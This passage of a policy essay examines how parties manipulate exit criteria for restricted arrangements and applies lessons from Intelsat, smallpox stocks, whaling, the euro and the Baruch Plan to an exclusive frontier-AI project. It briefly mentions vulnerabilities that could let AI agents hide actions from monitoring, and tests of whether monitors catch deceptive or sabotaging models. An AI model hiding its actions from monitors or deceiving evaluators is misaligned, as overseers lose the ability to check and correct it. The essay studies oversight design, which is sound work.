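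Outsiders had little chance to object to the restart beforehand, because OpenAI announced it on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported vulnerabilities that they found in a separate pilot review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, and that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

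OpenAI could reasonably say that waiting for outside verification would have prolonged a pause its competitors were not observing. An exclusive project would have no competitors to fall behind, so it could let outsiders check the repairs before resuming work.

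## What the cases share and which designs resist manipulation

OpenAI alone decided when its September pause should end, while more parties had a say in the Microsoft contract and the four older regimes. The tables below compare who held the protected position, who judged the criterion and how each side manipulated it. For the euro, "exit" means admitting a new country.

| Case | Who held the protected position | Criterion | Who judged | If the parties could not agree |
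|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft | AGI | OpenAI's board, from 2025 with an expert panel | Microsoft kept its rights |
| Intelsat | The operator that its members owned | No "significant economic harm" to Intelsat | The members, in advisory findings | A member that had consulted could go ahead |
| Smallpox stocks | The United States and Russia | Completion of "essential" research | WHO's member states, with expert advice | The holders kept the virus |
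| Whaling | Nobody, since the ban covered everyone | A scientific review of catch limits | Three quarters of the votes | The ban continued |
| The euro | Countries already admitted | Five economic tests | The EU's ministers, on reports from the Commission and the ECB | The applicant stayed out |

| Case | Moves to delay the exit | Moves to hasten it | What ended the arrangement | Could anyone undo a mistaken exit? |
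|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | A profit test and talk of a later milestone | An alleged plan to declare AGI early | A date and a cap, in 2026 | Largely, with money |
| Intelsat | Stricter criteria proposed while applications were pending | Calling public services private | A change in American policy, then cables | Largely, since the loss was revenue |
| Smallpox stocks | New research needs | Little beyond pressing for a date | Nothing yet | Only by rebuilding the virus |
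| Whaling | Conditions added after 1982 | "Scientific" catches and recruited votes | Nothing yet, though Japan left in 2019 | Yes, while enough whales survived |
| The euro | A strict reading of the inflation limit | One-off receipts and false deficits | Each country's admission | Not in practice |

A mistaken exit from an exclusive AI project would be harder to undo than a mistake in most of these cases. The whaling commission could have returned its catch limits to zero if it had set them too high, but outsiders who had learned to build frontier AI would keep that knowledge. The nearest parallels are the destruction of the smallpox virus and the admission of Greece to the euro. Incumbents would therefore have a better argument for waiting than Intelsat ever had with telephone satellites. But waiting also does damage that is hard to repair. After fifteen years, a state that has stayed out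 of frontier research has lost its research teams, and the monopoly may be strong enough to ignore the verifier.

Outright falsification was rare, the clear examples being Greece's deficits and the Soviet whaling records. The parties put more effort into arguing over words that the drafters had left open, such as "significant", "essential" and "sufficiently diminishing". They could do this in good faith, which is partly why the arguments lasted so long.

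The default rule predicted the outcome better than the evidence did in the smallpox and whaling cases. Intelsat is an exception, because its default favoured the rivals on paper but national telephone authorities kept them out by refusing to deal with them. Microsoft and the United States gave up their protected positions after coming to value them less, not because a verifier found that the criterion had been met. The euro's tests came closest to working as written, although ministers were lenient with Italy. These five cases, chosen because each attached a condition to a restriction, can suggest how manipulation works but not how often it happens.

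### Criteria fixed before members know their position

Members have less reason to manipulate a rule before they know whom it will help. The whaling commission fixed its catch formula in 1994, and only whalers it could not bind have changed it since. Governments never closed the list of smallpox research needs, and it grew. Companies can change their own promises even more easily. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them under competitive pressure.

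*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) gives another reason to fix the bar early. In its model, a company pays for research on a product and an evaluator approves or rejects it. The company gains from approval whether or not the product is good, while the evaluator gains only if it is good and loses if it is bad. Because the evaluator doesn't pay for the research, it keeps asking for a little more, and its bar ends up above the point where approval becomes worthwhile to it. (In the rent model's terms, the bar exceeds L/(L + B) even though the evaluator earns no rent.) The company foresees this and abandons some promising products too early. If the evaluator commits at the start to a fixed and somewhat lower bar, the company does more research and both sides gain.

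Henry and Ottaviani illustrate the model with American drug law. From 1938, after a toxic medicine killed about 106 people, drug companies had to submit safety data before selling a drug, and the FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more. The reforms of 1962, which followed the thalidomide birth defects, moved the agency towards setting standards before research began.

This result applies to a laboratory in an excluded state that wants to enter the field and must pay for its own safety research. It doesn't apply to incumbents who are supposed to research how to open the field, because they lose from approval, so a lower bar would not make them hurry. The model also assumes that all results are public and that nobody can reverse an approval. It further finds that, when research is expensive, society may do better if the evaluator cannot ask for more. That finding should not be applied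 to AI, because the model leaves out harm to bystanders.

The United States and China already know that they lead in AI, so the chance to write rules without knowing whom they will favor has partly gone. Drafters could recover some of it by delaying amendments. A change to the criteria might take effect only four years after its adoption, and never for an application already under review. Such a rule would have stopped Intelsat's management from proposing stricter criteria while five American applications were pending. But a faulty test would also survive for four years, and either side could notice a flaw that helped it and keep quiet. An exception could let the verifier suspend a test that experts from both sides agree is broken, without letting it write a new one alone.

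### Refusals that state what would suffice

An incumbent can refuse indefinitely if each refusal is independent of the last, but if it must write down what evidence would have changed its answer, it has to address that statement the next time. Lithuania received something close to such a statement in 2006. Once it could claim to meet the published inflation limit, anyone could see that the refusal rested on the Commission's forecast. John Gummer's three tests for whaling were weaker, because passing them would have earned only a discussion.

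An exit clause could go further than either. With each refusal, the verifier would name a result, and an applicant that reached it by the next review would move up one stage. The verifier could add a new reason for refusal only if the evidence for it had not existed at the time of the earlier refusal. Under that rule, the laboratory synthesis of horsepox would have counted as a new reason to keep the smallpox stocks, but the wish for the best possible verification of diagnostic tests probably would not have.

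An incumbent could still comply by naming an impossible result. Reviewers can check for this by asking whether the project's own systems meet the standard it sets for others, although a guarded facility may safely run systems that forty developers could not. Excluded states could also exploit the requirement, because a very exact statement of what would suffice would show their developers what to train on. The refusal should therefore specify a property and a level, such as detecting 95% of sabotage attempts in unseen cases, and keep the cases secret.

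### A verifier that both sides choose

In international arbitration, each side commonly appoints an equal number of judges, who then agree on a chair. None of the five cases used this method, so the evidence for it is indirect. The advisory committee on smallpox research assembled the panel that reviewed its own programme, and the FCC deferred to the president on Intelsat. The most independent finding in the five cases came from the International Court of Justice, which neither Japan nor Australia controlled. It ruled against a whaling programme that Japan had authorised through permits.

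A side that benefits from delay can refuse to appoint anyone, so the agreement needs an outside body to fill the seat after a fixed number of days. Each side may also appoint loyalists whose votes cancel out, leaving the chair to decide alone. A harder problem is that the people who understand frontier systems best will have worked for the project, just as variola specialists have usually worked with the two laboratories.

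In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a different kind of verifier, a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both laboratories and governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which every hunter prefers to cooperate but will do so only if confident that the others will. Evaluators inside the companies could provide some of the assurance that the players lack, but Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators engaged by the laboratories, applying thresholds that the laboratories define, cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

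Their objection is stronger for an exclusive project, because the excluded states would have even less reason to trust its evaluators. But citizens without technical training cannot judge whether a monitor would catch a deceptive model. The rent model suggests a way to divide the work between citizens and testers. The loss L and the benefit B depend on how people value disasters, growth and freedom from a monopoly, and an assembly has at least as good a claim as a committee of engineers to weigh those. Testers should estimate the confidence p. A forum essay, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, similarly suggests that assemblies could set limits on officials in advance and later review whether they acted legitimately.

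Governments could manipulate an assembly by influencing who sits on it or which experts brief its members. Incumbents might also ignore it. In the August essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore wanted public deliberation to produce a global constitution for AI and compared its force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce. A treaty could bind the verifier to the assembly's figure for tolerable risk, but the incumbents would first have to agree to the treaty.

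### Registered tests with undisclosed items

Registering tests in advance lets the verifier know how many the developer ran, and the whaling judgment showed the value of registering plans. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them. The audit of SWE-bench Verified showed the problem with public questions.

Test items don't have to be kept perfectly secret. Suppose that a system can pass 80% of the items its developer hasn't seen and needs 90% overall. If it always passes items its developer has seen, the developer must have seen half the test to reach the cut-off. A small leak could change the result only for a system already near the cut-off.

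Who controls the questions matters more. If the project's staff write them, the project's own systems may train on them, and outsiders will suspect this even if it never happens. Incumbents could also write questions that no system can answer. Each side could instead write half of a large pool of questions. The verifier would draw from the pool at random and publish the questions after use. Publication would expose unfair questions, but each round would need new ones.

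Strict reporting rules can discourage informative tests. Alonso and Câmara (2023), in *Organizing Data Analytics*, model an organisation in which one party designs a test, another privately sees the result and can misreport it at a cost, and a third can audit the report. They find that encouraging informative tests and discouraging misreporting often conflict. In an exclusive project, staff who expected a severe audit might register only tests whose results they would be happy to report, which is a reason to let outsiders design the tests.

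### Testers paid to find failures

QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports, and nothing in its task rewarded it for finding a hazard. Paying testers for each serious failure they find provides that reward. Adding more attackers can also expose failures. In the public challenge that Finke describes, participants fully broke safeguards that the first group of testers could not.

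Tests that find no failures are informative only in proportion to the effort behind them. If testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds, they can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n. So 300 unsuccessful attempts support an upper limit of 1% per attempt, and 3,000 support a limit of 0.1%. In practice these results give less assurance, because testers copy one another's ideas and their attempts aren't independent. An attacker may also need to succeed only once.

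Developers can exploit this arithmetic by paying for thousands of weak attempts and quoting the total. Incumbents can pay for trivial failures and present a long list of them. A severity scale fixed in advance would limit both tricks. The rewards should come from a fund that neither side controls, since a developer that pays the testers can reduce the rewards for finding failures. Insiders would have to be ineligible, because an engineer could plant a flaw and share the reward with whoever reports it.

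### Several unlike measures

A developer that games one measure may leave others untouched. France Télécom's payment lowered France's 1997 deficit but not its inflation or interest rates. Using several measures helps only if they fail in different ways, and benchmarks that all rise with general capability are nearly equivalent to a single benchmark.

A simulation in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) shows that combining measures in a formula is also risky. A standard statistical rule predicts an outcome from three kinds of behaviour. Its average squared error is 0.27 when people ignore the rule and almost 4,000 when they adjust their behaviour to it. Re-estimating the rule on the distorted data moves most of the weight from the first behaviour to the second, and people then distort the second. The error falls to 626 after this re-estimate, rises to 4,332 after the next, and is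 11,612 after a thousand rounds. The size of these errors depends on invented numbers and on manipulation being easy, but a verifier who replaces each gamed benchmark with another could find that the new one is gamed too.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, explain why a decision-maker should respond less strongly to manipulable data than the data would justify. In their model, an applicant's score is its true quality plus gaming, which increases with the applicant's ability to game and with β, how strongly the decision depends on the score. A naive decision-maker treats scores as if they were honest (β = 1) and provokes heavy gaming. One who keeps re-estimating β settles at the value that fits the data it generates, 0.7 in their example. They prove that the best policy is to commit to a lower β, say 0.6, even though the resulting data would justify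 about 0.75.

To see the size of the effect, suppose quality and gaming ability are unrelated, and gaming ability varies just enough to make re-estimation settle at 0.7. The baseline for the error is a decision-maker who ignores the score.

| Policy | β | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Commit to a weaker response | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Keep re-estimating | 0.7 | 0.30 |
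| Take the score at face value | 1 | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement comes from expecting the gaming, and the commitment adds a little more. Frankel and Kartik assume that the decision is a linear function of the score, that gaming achieves nothing useful, and that the decision-maker cares only about accuracy and can keep a promise. A yes-or-no exit fits this model poorly, but a staged exit fits better because the verifier could respond to a high score with a small step. The incumbents could then abuse the principle by arguing that every good result deserves a very weak response.

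Requiring an applicant to pass every measure has the same weakness as requiring it to pass all 20 tests, because incumbents can block a safe system by adding more. Allowing a failure or two would help, but a developer could then skip the most important measure. The parties should therefore make that measure compulsory and let only the others compensate for one another. They would have to choose it before anyone had results.

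### A default that shifts over time

A ten-member project shows how much the default rule alone can affect the outcome. Each member has a bar, the confidence in safety above which it prefers to open the field. Four members without a real share in the project have bars of 0.64, 0.64, 0.70 and 0.80. Two neutral members each have a bar of 0.90. Four incumbents with a monopoly rent have bars of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 1.00. All ten accept the same evidence and vote honestly.

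| Rule | Field opens once confidence passes | Whose bar decides |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus to exit | 1.00, so never | The most reluctant incumbent |
| Seven votes to exit | 0.95 | An incumbent |
| Six votes to exit, or six to continue | 0.90 | A neutral member |
| Seven votes to continue | 0.80 | A member without a real share |
| Consensus to continue | 0.64 | The two members keenest to open |

If exit requires consensus, a single incumbent can block opening the field, whereas if continuing requires consensus, a single member without a real share can end the monopoly. Neither has to manipulate the evidence to do so. Depending on which rule that one clause sets, the same ten governments either open the field at 0.64 or never open it.

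The parties could use the middle rows as a timetable. Opening might need seven votes for the first five years. From the sixth year, continued exclusivity would need a fresh vote with at least six in favour, and from the eleventh year it would need seven. Keeping the field closed would become harder as the monopoly aged, without any change to the wording of the exit criterion. The later rule would still allow a justified monopoly to continue, which answers the fair objection from supporters of exclusivity that AI does not become safer because a date has passed. If confidence stood at 0.75 in year eleven, seven of the ten would vote to keep the field closed.

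Both sides could work around the timetable by recruiting members, as both camps did in the whaling commission, so the agreement should fix the electorate or count old and new members separately. A member that earns no rent from the project might still vote for renewal because it feared an abrupt lapse, so a failed renewal should open only the next stage. The incumbents' most effective move would be to abolish the renewals.

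The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lost the possibility of periodic renewal in this way. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other parties from acquiring the bomb, and in return all parties promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament. It came into force in 1970 and required a conference 25 years later to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 Indonesia and other states proposed successive 25-year periods, but the conference adopted the indefinite extension without a vote, together with a stronger review process and disarmament goals that included a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996.

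States finished the text of the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force. The non-nuclear states can protest at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences every five years, but they can no longer make the treaty's survival depend on the nuclear states' progress toward disarmament.

How much the non-nuclear states lost by giving up the renewal vote in 1995 is open to dispute. Most of them wanted their neighbours to stay without the bomb, so their threat to let the treaty lapse was never very credible. The vote also could not have taken weapons from the five nuclear states, whereas a failed renewal of an exclusive AI project would end the incumbents' legal privilege. Excluded states would therefore have more to lose by giving up their vote. An exclusive project's charter could cap each renewal at five years and require every party's consent to change the cap. Incumbents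 would then need each excluded signatory's consent to make the monopoly permanent, though they could try to win it with promises like those of 1995.

### Smaller rents through shared benefits

In the rent model, the more an incumbent would lose by opening, the higher it sets the bar for doing so, so sharing the gains more widely may lower that bar. Microsoft could give up exclusivity more easily because it had a stake in OpenAI. But sharing can also give more owners a reason to protect the income, as it did at Intelsat, whose part-owners included the national telephone authorities that kept out its rivals.

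The terms of payment decide which effect prevails. Take a neutral state with a loss of 90 and a benefit of 10, and give it a dividend worth 3:

| Dividend | The state's bar |
|---|---|
| Stops when the field opens | 0.93 |
| Continues either way | 0.90 |
| Starts only when the field opens | 0.87 |

A dividend doesn't affect a state's judgement if it is a fixed sum that continues whether or not the project opens. A percentage of the project's earnings would still have some effect, because competition would reduce those earnings after the opening. Giving excluded states access to the project's systems before the exit should also weaken the opposite pressure, to open too early. An excluded state that would gain 40 from a safe opening has a bar of 0.64, which rises to 0.75 if it already has half of that gain.

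Incumbents could promise benefits and deliver them late, or supply finished products while keeping the knowledge needed to build them. They would also have reason to exaggerate their rent if the others offered to compensate them for it. Military advantage would remain, so sharing benefits can reduce the motive to manipulate the exit criteria but probably can't remove it.

### Staged and reversible opening

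Each stage of a gradual opening puts less at risk than opening fully at once would. With a loss of 90 and a benefit of 10, full opening requires a confidence of 0.90. A first stage that admitted a few inspected laboratories might risk a loss of 10 for a benefit of 5, and would require a confidence of only 0.67. Experience with those laboratories would inform the next decision. Intelsat's limited approvals and its later, rising allowance of telephone circuits worked similarly.

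Whether a stage is reversible depends on what outsiders receive in it. The verifier can take some things back more easily than others, which suggests an order:

1. Use of the project's systems over a network, which the project can switch off.
2. Research on the project's own computers, under supervision.
3. Licensed training elsewhere, on chips that inspectors can count.
4. Publication of methods and models, which nobody can reverse.

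An excluded state could copy methods during the second stage, so a later reversal would change little. An incumbent could agree to the first two stages and then stop, or cite a minor accident as grounds for going back to the beginning. Reversals need their own rule. For example, any three members could suspend a stage for six months, after which it would resume unless seven voted to extend the suspension.

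Stages also raise the question of who must move first. Governments have already failed to agree on that for a plan much like an exclusive project. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), an American proposal that Bernard Baruch presented to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, would have created an International Atomic Development Authority to manage all dangerous nuclear plants, control uranium supplies and hold the "sole and exclusive right" to research atomic explosives. The plan did not specify when that right would end, though it provided for constant re-examination of the line between dangerous and harmless activities.

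The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. Under Baruch's offer, it would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and give the Authority its knowledge once the parties had agreed on a control system, put it into effective operation and set up punishments for violations. The charter was to lay down the stages or the means of moving between them. But the American commitment depended on "an adequate system of control becoming fully effective", and on American constitutional processes. A government that wanted to keep its bombs could have called the controls inadequate at any stage.

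The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. A telegram in the American diplomatic record, signed Smith, quotes Andrei Gromyko's proposal to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, the Soviets argued that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others. Neither side changed its position in the next six months.

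Each position was reasonable, but it also suited the side that held it. Disarming before controls worked would have left the United States relying on promises from a government that was secretly developing its own bomb. Accepting inspection first would have opened Soviet industry to foreigners while the Americans kept their weapons. The Soviet position was less one-sided than it sounds. In a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand, the Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky denies that his side had ever considered a ban sufficient. He called the proposed agency an international trust that the United States would dominate through its voting majority.

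Baruch also insisted that no state should be able to veto punishment for a violation, a clause some delegates privately called "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. The commission adopted its report by ten votes to none on December 30, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, ending the American monopoly without any agreement.

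A better order of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, an introduction to Soviet documents, notes that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that a dispute over the order of steps can hide an unwillingness to agree than that a better order would have produced a treaty.

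For an exclusive AI project, the practical alternative is for both sides to exchange small steps on the same day. The project might give an excluded state's researchers supervised access to its computers on the day that inspectors start work in that state's data centres. If either side stopped, both could withdraw without losing much. The exchange would become harder when the project had to publish its methods, because a state can expel inspectors at any time but the project cannot take back a published method. Incumbents would have an honest reason to ask for several years of working inspections before publication, and excluded states would have reason to want the number of years written into the charter.
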